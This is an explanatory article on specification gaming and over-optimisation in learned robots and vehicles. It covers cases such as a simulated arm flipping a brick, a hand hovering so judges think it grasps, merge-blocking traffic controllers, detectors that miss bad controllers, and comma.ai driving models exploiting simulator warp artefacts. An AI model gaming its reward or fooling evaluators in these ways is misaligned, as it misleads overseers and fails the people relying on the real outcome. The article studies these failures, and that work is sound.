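# Specification gaming and over-optimisation in robots and vehicles that learn from fleet data

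## How a learned machine can score well and behave badly

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies a machine-learning system's stated objective without achieving the outcome its designers wanted. Over-optimisation is a related failure in which developers push a measurable score so far that further gains stop improving the real result or begin to harm it. Many of the best-known cases come from video games and language models. Both failures can also arise in robots and self-driving vehicles, because their makers increasingly train them on rewards, simulators and recordings, and choose between versions using measurements from machines already in use.

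A learned machine can score well and behave badly because the proxy it is scored on can differ from the intended outcome. The intended outcome is the result the designers want, whether or not anything measures it, such as a parcel that arrives unbroken or a car journey that endangers nobody. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for that result, such as parcels moved per hour or miles between human takeovers. Engineers need proxies because nobody knows how to write "drive well" as a formula. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains that good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex.

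### Two ways to train a controller

A learned controller, technically called a "policy", is a trained model that turns sensor readings into a machine's actions. For example, it may take in camera images and joint angles and output motor commands or steering angles. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters. In most deployed machines, the parameters then stay fixed until somebody installs a new version.

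One way to train a controller is imitation. People drive the car or steer the robot arm by remote control, engineers record what the sensors showed and what the person did, and training adjusts the parameters until the controller's output resembles the person's. Designers don't have to write down an objective, but the machine is limited to what people can demonstrate. Imitation also has a characteristic weakness, which the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls compounding error. A small mistake takes the machine into a situation the demonstrator rarely met. The controller is less accurate there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger, and it drifts further from anything in the recordings.

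Close agreement with the recordings is therefore only a proxy for doing the job. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) cites a robot-manipulation study in which researchers saved many versions of a controller during training. The version that best predicted unseen recordings performed the task significantly worse than the version with the highest success rate.

The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Training makes actions more likely if they tended to precede a high total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a home robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The reward may come from a formula, a person's judgement or a reward model, a second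 trained model that scores the machine's behaviour.

Some projects reward only the finished job. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fleet of 16 two-armed robots with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. But this works only if the machine succeeds often enough to learn from it. Dharna and colleagues describe the computer game *NetHack*, where the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that an untrained player learns nothing from rewards for success alone, so researchers commonly reward the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

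Imitation learning and reinforcement learning also use deployment data differently. When a person corrects a robot, imitation learning can use the correction as an example of the right action. Reinforcement learning can also use the failed attempt, partial progress and recoveries, provided something assigns them a reward. Many projects now combine the two methods.

### Gaming, over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

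Rudner and Toner distinguish three things that people often conflate when they talk about a machine's "goal". The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for example to move a mug quickly without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer wrote, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the machine does. In specification gaming, the machine's behaviour fits the design specification but not the ideal one.

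A machine can score well and behave badly without deliberately cheating. The *NetHack* programs had no information that camping was undesirable. The mistake can also lie outside the reward formula. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the training environment as part of the specification, so a false assumption about simulated physics can have the same effect as a badly written reward.

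Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so strongly that results on the real goal get worse. The standard demonstration is a language-model experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used the score from one large reward model, which they called the gold score, as the true measure of quality. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against these imperfect copies. As optimisation continued, the copies' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

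They plotted this against KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the optimised model's choice of answers with that of the reference policy, the model from which optimisation started. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, one of their fitted curves for the gold score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the growing cost of exploiting the copy's errors. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the result is worse than no optimisation at all.

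That formula describes best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The model produces $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. (Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with a different formula.) So selecting by an imperfect score can be enough to over-optimise it, which matters for any company that builds many versions of a controller and ships the one that scores best.

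The general idea is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law is usually worded "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark on monetary economics, through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997.

Goodhart's law is too sweeping as a law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. They distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Some errors in a proxy are harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy which overstates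 true quality by the same amount in every case still ranks all the cases correctly. A proxy causes trouble when its errors favour some behaviours over others and the optimisation can reach the favoured ones.

### The fleet loop

A company with many machines in service can use records of their work as training data. Engineers often call the resulting cycle a data flywheel, and it is much the same in warehouses, homes and streets.

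Fleet data consists of the machines' recordings of their operation, together with outcomes and human corrections. A large fleet produces far more than anyone can use, so the next step is to select from it. *Physical AI* sketches a fleet of drawer-opening robots that uploads every operator takeover and every pull with unusual force, but only a sample of the routine successes. People or software then label the selected data. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs, and the company generates better alternatives as training examples, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

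Next, engineers retrain the controller and compare the candidate with the version in service. Waymo runs candidates in its simulator, where the Critic checks the fixes, and then applies a separate safety review. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot data, recommends whether to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, and leaves the final step to a human operator. If the candidate passes, the company deploys it and the cycle starts again.

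Each round of the loop starts with different data because the new version behaves differently. A delivery robot that has learned to avoid steep ramps will return few recordings of them. *Physical AI* notes that hardware, sites and operators also change between rounds, which makes it hard to tell whether the loop is improving anything.

These loops have grown in scale. Wang and colleagues reported an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used training data from up to 96 robots and tested the result on two others that had contributed none. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026.

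### Four places where a proxy stands in for the result

A flawed reward is the obvious reason a learned machine can score well and behave badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone rewarded for radio coverage, which can earn that reward by hovering near users while it drains its battery to a dangerous level. Using a learned reward model or a human judge doesn't remove the problem, because the machine can exploit their mistakes. In one well-known case, a simulated hand won approval by hovering between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

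The simulator is a proxy for the world. Some tests replay recorded traffic, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video, because the other cars move but don't respond to the tested vehicle. A replay can't show whether another driver would have braked if the tested vehicle had cut in. Closed-loop simulators make the other traffic react, and some developers use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the machine's sensors will show after an action. Those reactions and predictions are also approximations, and a controller trained on them can learn to depend on their errors.

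Training data are a proxy for good behaviour. A demonstration shows what one person did, which may have been hurried or clumsy. An intervention, when a person takes over or corrects the machine, suggests that something was going wrong, but a nervous supervisor intervenes more often than a calm one, and an inattentive supervisor hardly at all. Faults in the machine can also make the data misleading. *Physical AI* warns that a loose camera mount should be repaired, and that engineers who retrain on every deviation may teach the controller to compensate for a deteriorating robot.

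The release metric, the last of these, is a number from tests or from the fleet that a company uses to decide whether to ship. *Physical AI* recommends keeping the test cases out of training but adds that this isn't enough. Each time developers accept or reject a candidate on the same cases, they fit the controller to those cases a little more. The remedy is to refresh the test set from time to time and hold back a final set. A better average for the whole fleet can also hide a decline on robots with one type of gripper.

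The evaluator's independence also matters. Waymo says that without a discerning Critic its driving system risks "grading its own homework", but it builds the driving system, simulator and Critic from the same underlying model. This has engineering advantages, but all three could share the same errors, so evidence from outside these systems is also desirable. Waymo does add human judgement and a safety review before deployment, and a separate check on each planned path while the car is driving.

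### An invented example

Suppose a warehouse is choosing between two picking robots. The figures are made up.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks per hour | 100 | 110 |
| Share of items damaged | 1% | 12% |
| Damaged items per hour | 1 | 13.2 |
| Good items per hour | 99 | 96.8 |

B beats A by 10% on picks per hour, the release metric, but A delivers slightly more undamaged items per hour. B would be ahead on both measures if its damage rate were below 10%, so a faster and slightly rougher robot could have been the right choice. Good items per hour is still a proxy, because it treats a crushed item as no worse than a missed pick. If every damaged item cancels the value of one good one, A scores 98 and B scores 83.6.

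The table shows that picks per hour is a bad way to choose between these two robots. It doesn't show that B has gamed anything. To judge that, for B or for any real case, takes four questions:

1. What did the developers measure, and what did they want?
2. What did the optimising: training, engineers adjusting the system, or selection among versions?
3. Did the behaviour score well while missing the intended outcome?
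4. Does a comparison show that the optimisation caused it?

Robot B was measured on picks, but the aim was intact goods. Training may have made a hard, fast grip more common because B's reward counted picks. An engineer may have raised the arm's speed to improve the figures, or the company may have tried twenty versions and kept the quickest. Wahi shows that the same flaw in a score can surface through training, selection or edits to a model's written instructions. In one working language-model system, an edited instruction that copied the vocabulary an automated judge preferred raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. The route matters because a new reward function won't help if the fault lies in how managers choose between versions.

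B does score well and miss the aim. Had it been slower as well as rougher, it would simply have been a bad robot.

The question about cause is the hardest to answer, and public evidence often can't settle it. Wahi's test for over-optimisation is whether the proxy rises from one step to the next while independently measured performance falls, so applying it requires a record of both. If B's predecessor also damaged 12% of items, the optimisation did not cause the problem. A fair comparison would run the old and new versions at the same time on similar goods and hardware, with enough picks to rule out chance.

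### Failures that look the same from outside

Distribution shift means that a machine meets conditions unlike its training data. Suppose B learned on cardboard boxes and the warehouse began to stock soft fruit. Damage would rise even if B had not been optimised further for pick count. Testing an older version on the same fruit would help to distinguish distribution shift from over-optimisation. The two can overlap, since a score that was accurate for boxes may be badly wrong for fruit, and further training on that score would then exploit the error. Wahi cautions against treating shift as the whole explanation, because a proxy can be wrong about behaviour the machine already showed before any optimisation began.

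Faulty labels are another possible explanation. If an inspection camera misses dents on the underside of a box, the training data counts some ruined items as successes, and B may only be reproducing those errors. It becomes gaming if training makes such dents more common because they aren't penalised.

A deliberate design choice can look the same as a misspecified objective. Managers may know that the robot damages parcels and accept this for the sake of speed during a holiday rush. The robot is then doing what its owners chose, and a customer with a crushed parcel has a complaint about that choice, not about a gap between the objective and the intention. Rudner and Toner similarly point out that a well-specified objective can still cause harm, because the designer may be malicious or indifferent, or because something unrelated to the objective may fail.

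Human error can also produce B's damage figures on a robot with a sensible reward, for example when a worker fits the wrong gripper or enters the wrong weight limit. The pick count would not reveal the mistake, but maintenance records and a test with the correct gripper would.

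## Simulated robots that earned reward without doing the task

A simulator makes it easier to find out why a machine behaved badly, because researchers set the reward, can record everything that happens, and can rerun the training with one thing changed. Much of the early evidence for specification gaming, including two of the most repeated examples, comes from simulated machines.

### The flipped brick

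Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The controller set the speeds of six arm joints and three fingers, and had 7.5 seconds per attempt. When only a finished stack earned reward, the controller succeeded too rarely to learn, so the researchers added shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for progress towards the goal. In the published version, reaching the brick earned 0.125, lifting it earned 0.25 and completing the stack earned 1.

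While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the controller learned to earn it by flipping the brick over. They describe this failure only in half a sentence and a video, but Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face and is much easier than carrying the brick to the other one.

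The paper does not describe a specific fix. The published reward requires the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers considered possible only if the arm was holding it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description of a stack would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top of the other brick.

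The shaping rewards also failed in ways that fixing the reference point would not have solved. In one case the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another it never stacked the brick, because doing so would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Popov and colleagues also avoided shaping rewards by starting each attempt partway through the task, at a point that a previously trained controller had reached. A reward for the finished stack was then enough, and every training run succeeded within a million steps. However, this method needs a person or a controller that can already do the task.

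### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the handwritten formula with a reward model. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model predicted a reward for every moment of a clip. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted totals for two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

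$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

A clip whose total predicted reward is one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. Training fitted the reward model to people's choices, while reinforcement learning trained the controller to maximise predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

The well-known grasping example appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied that paper, rather than in the paper itself. The reward was again the predicted approval of a human judge. The simulated hand hovered in front of the object without grasping it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This changed only what the judges could see, so it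 would not stop an exploit unrelated to depth.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports a failure that involved no human error. In one test on the video game *Pong*, the researchers collected all the comparisons between clips at the start of training, using a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip. Some of the resulting players avoided losing points but did not try to score, so they kept the ball in play endlessly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward because it had learned only from early, clumsy play. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the player changed. A company runs the same risk if it scores new versions with a reward model trained on an old version's behaviour.

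People often tell a story about a real machine alongside these two. A hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back. The story is plausible, and the exploit needs no simulator. But the owner told it in three sentences and gave no measurements, so it is weak evidence.

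### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically studied when gaming happens and whether better training makes it worse, which single examples can't show. They used four simulated environments: road traffic in which a learned controller drove some of the cars, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*.

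For each environment, the researchers wrote a "true" reward that represented the intended outcome and one or more deliberately flawed proxy rewards. They trained controllers on the proxies, then scored the controllers on the true reward.

| Environment | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
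| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Low health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Points and smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
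| *Riverraid* | Points | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost to the patient | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The researchers varied the optimiser's strength mainly by changing the size of the controller's neural network. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. Larger networks typically earned more proxy reward, but on five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward.

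Pan and colleagues checked the pattern in three other ways. In *Riverraid*, they trained for longer on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell, although a larger network had not caused such a fall. They also let the controller choose its acceleration more finely in the traffic simulation, and gave it better information in the epidemic simulation by testing more of the population. In both simulations, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about level. This is weaker evidence of over-optimisation by Wahi's test, which requires the proxy to rise.

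Two of the five harmful cases also depend heavily on what the researchers chose to call the true reward. The larger insulin controllers lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which a doctor might well call a success. They count as failures because they used more insulin, which cost more than they saved in hospital visits. The larger epidemic controllers imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The objection is that the public may not accept restrictions before visible signs of infection. These cases show that a controller will neglect whatever its reward leaves out, but not everyone would agree that the result was worse.

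### The controller that kept cars from merging

The clearest case comes from a simulated motorway with a slip road. A learned controller drove a car trying to join the motorway, while a standard model of human driving controlled the other cars. The designers wanted a short average commute, but they rewarded a high average speed.

Controllers with small networks merged the car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the motorway cars didn't have to slow down. The average speed rose because those cars greatly outnumbered the stopped one, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

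A made-up example shows how the average speed can rise while the average journey takes longer. Suppose ten cars are on a motorway, an eleventh is waiting to join, and each has 3 km to drive. If the eleventh car merges, all eleven travel at 15 metres per second and take 200 seconds. If it stops instead, the other ten travel at 20 metres per second, and the average speed across all eleven rises to 18.2 metres per second. But if the eleventh car is still waiting after an hour, the average journey time so far is about 464 seconds.

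Average speed on the merging road was also an unusually bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in the behaviour of controllers from early and late in training, and found a negative correlation only for this proxy. With other proxies, true reward could fall even when the correlation was strongly positive, so a good correlation is not enough to make a proxy safe to optimise.

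### Sudden shifts

With four of the proxies, the controllers behaved acceptably up to a certain network size, beyond which their behaviour changed markedly and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt shifts phase transitions.

The merging case suggests why true reward can drop suddenly as networks get larger. Merging and blocking are separate strategies, and a car that half-blocks the slip road probably gets the benefits of neither. A controller is therefore unlikely to shift gradually from one to the other, and may switch only when it can find and carry out the better-scoring strategy. A developer who plotted true reward against network size for the smaller controllers would see no sign of the coming drop.

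The researchers therefore tried to detect bad controllers without using the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted controller, usually a fairly small one that behaved acceptably. They then ran an unknown controller in the simulator and, at regular intervals, compared the actions the two would choose in the same situation. The more the choices differed, the more suspicious the unknown controller was. The three detectors measured the difference using Jensen–Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance, which both measure the distance between probability distributions, and took either its average or its range over a run.

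Pan and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen bad controller as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so a score of 50% is no better than chance. The best score was 88.9%, on a road that narrowed from four lanes to one, and the worst was 45.2%, on the epidemic test. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tests. On the controllers trained to maximise average speed at the merge, the two detectors that used average distance scored 52.7% and 55.4%, and the third scored 71.4%.

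This weakness arises because a controller can differ from a trusted one by being better. The tests were also small, with between 10 and 23 controllers each, and the researchers excluded any controller they found hard to label as good or bad. A detector would probably do worse on a realistic mixture of controllers. If developers used the detector's score in training, the controller might learn to evade detection.

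### When a proxy is "unhackable"

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy could be completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, this means that for some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

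If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Improving a policy's score on it can never make the true result worse.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

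The policy that the owner likes less scores higher on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy instead counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a policy that scores higher cleans at least one more of those two rooms. Leaving the kitchen dirty can cancel that advantage but can't reverse it, so this proxy is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen.

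The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. The first scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and small changes to a random policy's probabilities can shift those frequencies in any direction. Unless both rewards increase fastest in the same direction, some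 small shift raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even if only policies with nearly the best possible score are allowed.

Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list of policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This leaves some hope for a company choosing between a dozen finished versions of a controller, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the company's own metric is unhackable.

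The theorem also doesn't show how often gaming occurs. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny and training would never find either. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which would score badly on clean dishes and very well on what people want. They say their definition is arguably too strict. Pan and colleagues found that five of the nine proxies they studied were harmful, but that doesn't give a rate either, because they built all nine to be flawed.

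A later definition is closer to what engineers worry about. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024 to consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

### What carries over to real robots

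Some of these failures could also happen on real robots. A real arm with the same faulty grasping reward could flip a brick, and a real hand could block a camera. Other exploits depend on errors in the simulator's physics. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. That trick would probably fail on hardware, so a controller that has exploited its simulator may not work in the real world and may show no sign of the exploit.

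In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 functions, and the researchers trained a simulated robot on each and selected the function that produced the best task score. GPT-4 then received the training results and tried to improve on that function. After five rounds, its reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks.

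The task score was itself a proxy. The researchers also produced another version of a humanoid learning to run by giving GPT-4 written comments on how the robot moved. When 20 people watched videos of both versions, a large majority preferred the one trained with comments, which ran a little slower but had a steadier gait that looked safer.

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, which was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. They explain that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so choosing rewards by that score favours those without safety terms. They therefore told GPT-4 that the controller would run on a real robot, and asked for a steady body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits.

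The real robot didn't walk with the original Eureka reward, but averaged 1.21 metres per second with the safety instructions. The comparison is fair because neither controller had trained with domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during simulation so that the controller doesn't rely on one set of values. Adding domain randomisation raised the average to 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a reward and randomisation settings designed by people.

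It would be too simple to say that the original reward ignored safety. It did penalise jerky actions and rotation of the body. But it subtracted those penalties from the reward for speed, so enough speed could pay for them. The safer reward multiplied its terms together:

$$\text{reward} = \text{speed} \times \text{height} \times \text{orientation} \times \text{joint limits} \times \text{smoothness}.$$

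If any joint goes past its limit, the joint-limit term is zero and the robot earns nothing at that moment, however fast it is moving. The new reward also had terms for the body's height and orientation, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

It also doesn't prove that the first controller gamed the simulator. The robot's failure fits that explanation, but an ordinary mismatch between simulated and real physics could also have caused it. Another test showed that the simulated physics mattered. The researchers kept the safer reward but let GPT-4 choose the randomisation ranges without guidance on which values the controller could handle. Fifteen of the 16 resulting controllers were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection.

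Human judges would not necessarily catch such problems from video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor torques from their simulated tasks because people can't see torque in a clip. Rewards learned from video can therefore miss excessive torque, which can burn out a motor on a real robot.

Designers who know where a simulator is wrong can sometimes limit how much reward a robot earns from the error. Ma and colleagues also trained a robot hand to rotate a cube, and the simulator sometimes reported impossibly fast spinning. They capped the task score at 0.25 radians per second, so faster spinning earned nothing extra, whether it was real or a simulator error. The best controller still turned the real cube nearly three times as far in 20 seconds as the human-designed one, although the average controller dropped it sooner.

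A simulator can also make a task harder than it is in reality. Ma and colleagues trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball in a simulator that treated the ball as rigid, and they disturbed the robot heavily during training. The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where it wore a loose safety strap.

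## A driving model that learned its simulator's flaws

Comma.ai, an American company, sells a device that owners install in an ordinary car. Its open-source software, openpilot, steers, accelerates and brakes within fixed limits, while the driver stays responsible and must be ready to take over. By late 2026, the company counted more than 30,000 cars and 414 million miles driven. It trains new versions of the software on video from these cars. An early training method produced a controller that exploited flaws in its simulator and then failed on the road.

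### Why imitation drifts

In Comma.ai's simplest method, a network learned to imitate the human driver by predicting the driver's path from video. Its predictions were mostly right, but in tests the car wandered out of its lane.

If a person is driving 10 cm to the left of centre in a long, straight lane, their most likely path is straight ahead, because few people bother to correct 10 cm. A controller that has learned the most likely human path therefore keeps the error. Wind, steering lag or a rounding error then adds a few more centimetres, and nothing in its training teaches the controller to steer back to the centre.

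### The warped video

To learn to recover, a controller needs training examples that show the road from a wrong position and the way back. Recordings of competent drivers contain few of these, so comma.ai generated them in a simulator. The simulator replayed a recorded drive, moved the car sideways from its true position, and warped each image to approximate the view from there. The warp treated everything in the image as flat road, which works for small shifts but badly distorts the scene for large ones. The training target was always the path the human had driven, so a controller placed 10 cm to the left of it had to steer right.

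The resulting controller drove well in the simulator, even when the engineers added noise. In a real car it never recovered from its mistakes. The explanation has four steps:

1. When the simulated car was on the human's path, the simulator showed the original image without any warp.
2. When the car was off that path, the direction and amount of warp matched the direction and size of the error.
3. The controller could therefore find the human's path by measuring the warp, which was much easier than learning where people drive on a given road.
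4. A real camera never produces a warped image, so on the road the controller always predicted that it was already on the right path.

As a simplification, let $d$ be the car's distance from the human's path and $w$ the amount of warp, in the same units. In the simulator $w = d$, so a correction of $-w$ is exactly right. On the road $w = 0$ whatever $d$ is, so the correction is always zero.

Comma.ai's engineers called these models "cheaters". This was specification gaming, because the controller predicted the human's path in the simulator but couldn't bring a real car back to its lane. It also shows that gaming can happen without a reward, since the controller was trained only to match correct answers.

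The company illustrated the failure with videos but gave no measurements. The best evidence for its explanation is that hiding the warp from the controller restored the driving.

### Removing the warp from the features

The engineers considered building a simulator without obvious artefacts (visible flaws in its images) but judged this too hard. Instead, they tried to make the controller insensitive to the artefacts.

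The controller had a vision network, which compressed the images into a list of numbers called features, and a second network, which turned the features into a path. The engineers first trained the vision network on unwarped video by plain imitation. Information about warping is useless for that task, so they hoped the features would not contain it, but tests showed that the features still did.

The engineers then added a penalty on information. The vision network now had to minimise

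$$\text{path error} + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{features} \,\|\, \text{standard noise}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and standard noise means random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The divergence is zero if the features have this same distribution for every image, in which case they carry no information. Any detail that the network keeps has to reduce the path error by enough to cover its penalty. The curve of the road does so. The amount of warp never does, because none of the training images is warped. (Here the KL divergence limits what one part of a controller can pass to another, not how far a model moves from its reference policy.)

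Finally, the engineers froze the vision network and trained a new second network on its features in the simulator. This controller drove well both in simulation and in a real car. The new second network also had a memory of earlier frames, which the simple version lacked, so the two versions differed in more than how they were trained. According to *Autonomy* (Schäfer, 2024), a history of the project by comma.ai's head of autonomy, the company released this kind of steering as an option in March 2021 and made it the default in July 2022.

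The repair had a cost, because a penalty on all information also removes useful detail. The company's announcement *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022) explains that the weight $\beta$ needed careful tuning and that the penalty limited information only on average, so some images could still pass more than others. The engineers replaced it with a fixed limit for every image. They scaled the features to a set strength and added random noise during training, so that each number could carry at most

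$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{SNR}) \text{ bits},$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At a ratio of 3, for example, each number carries at most one bit. The engineers chose a ratio that allowed about 700 bits per image. The release notes, *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.0*, describe this as a tenfold increase that made the model "dramatically more accurate", so the earlier penalty had probably left only about 70 bits and cost a good deal of accuracy. The same release also introduced a new simulator and a new form of memory, so the extra bits may not deserve all the credit.

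A limit of 700 bits, or even 70, can't by itself prevent this kind of cheating, because eight bits are enough to distinguish 256 sideways positions. The method depends on training the vision network on a task where the warp is of no use, and some information about the warp could still reach the controller. By version 0.9.0 the simulator no longer treated the scene as flat, but estimated the distance to each part of the image and redrew the view from the new position. To check for cheating, the engineers tested with different distance-estimation algorithms from those used in training, because a controller that depended on one algorithm's errors should do worse with another's.

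### Two simulators compared

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem more generally. The simulator's images contained artefacts from wrong distance estimates, from areas that the original camera couldn't see, and from reflections and headlights that didn't move as they should. The driving model could exploit these artefacts because they correlated with the displacement, the difference between the recorded position and the simulated one. An artefact unrelated to displacement would make an image less realistic but wouldn't reveal the expected answer.

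The artefacts also grew with displacement, so the researchers typically kept it below 4 metres. Within that limit, the model can practise steering within a lane but has little room to practise choosing a speed, because a simulated car travelling 1 metre per second slower than the recorded one reaches the limit in four seconds.

Their alternative was a world model trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings. Given the images so far and the car's next position, it generates the next image. It also has to supply the correct path back to good driving. According to a companion post with the same title as the paper, a world model given only the past has the same weakness as plain imitation and doesn't recover. The researchers therefore gave it part of the recorded future, so that its planned path led to where the human driver ended up. The controller doesn't have access to the future, and learns to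 predict the actions that the world model would take.

Goff and colleagues compared three controllers: one trained only by imitation, one trained in the simulator that redraws recorded video, and one trained in the world model.

| | Imitation only | Redrawn video | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
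| Path error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of driving time in use | not reported | 27.63% | 29.92% |
| Share of distance in use | not reported | 48.10% | 52.49% |

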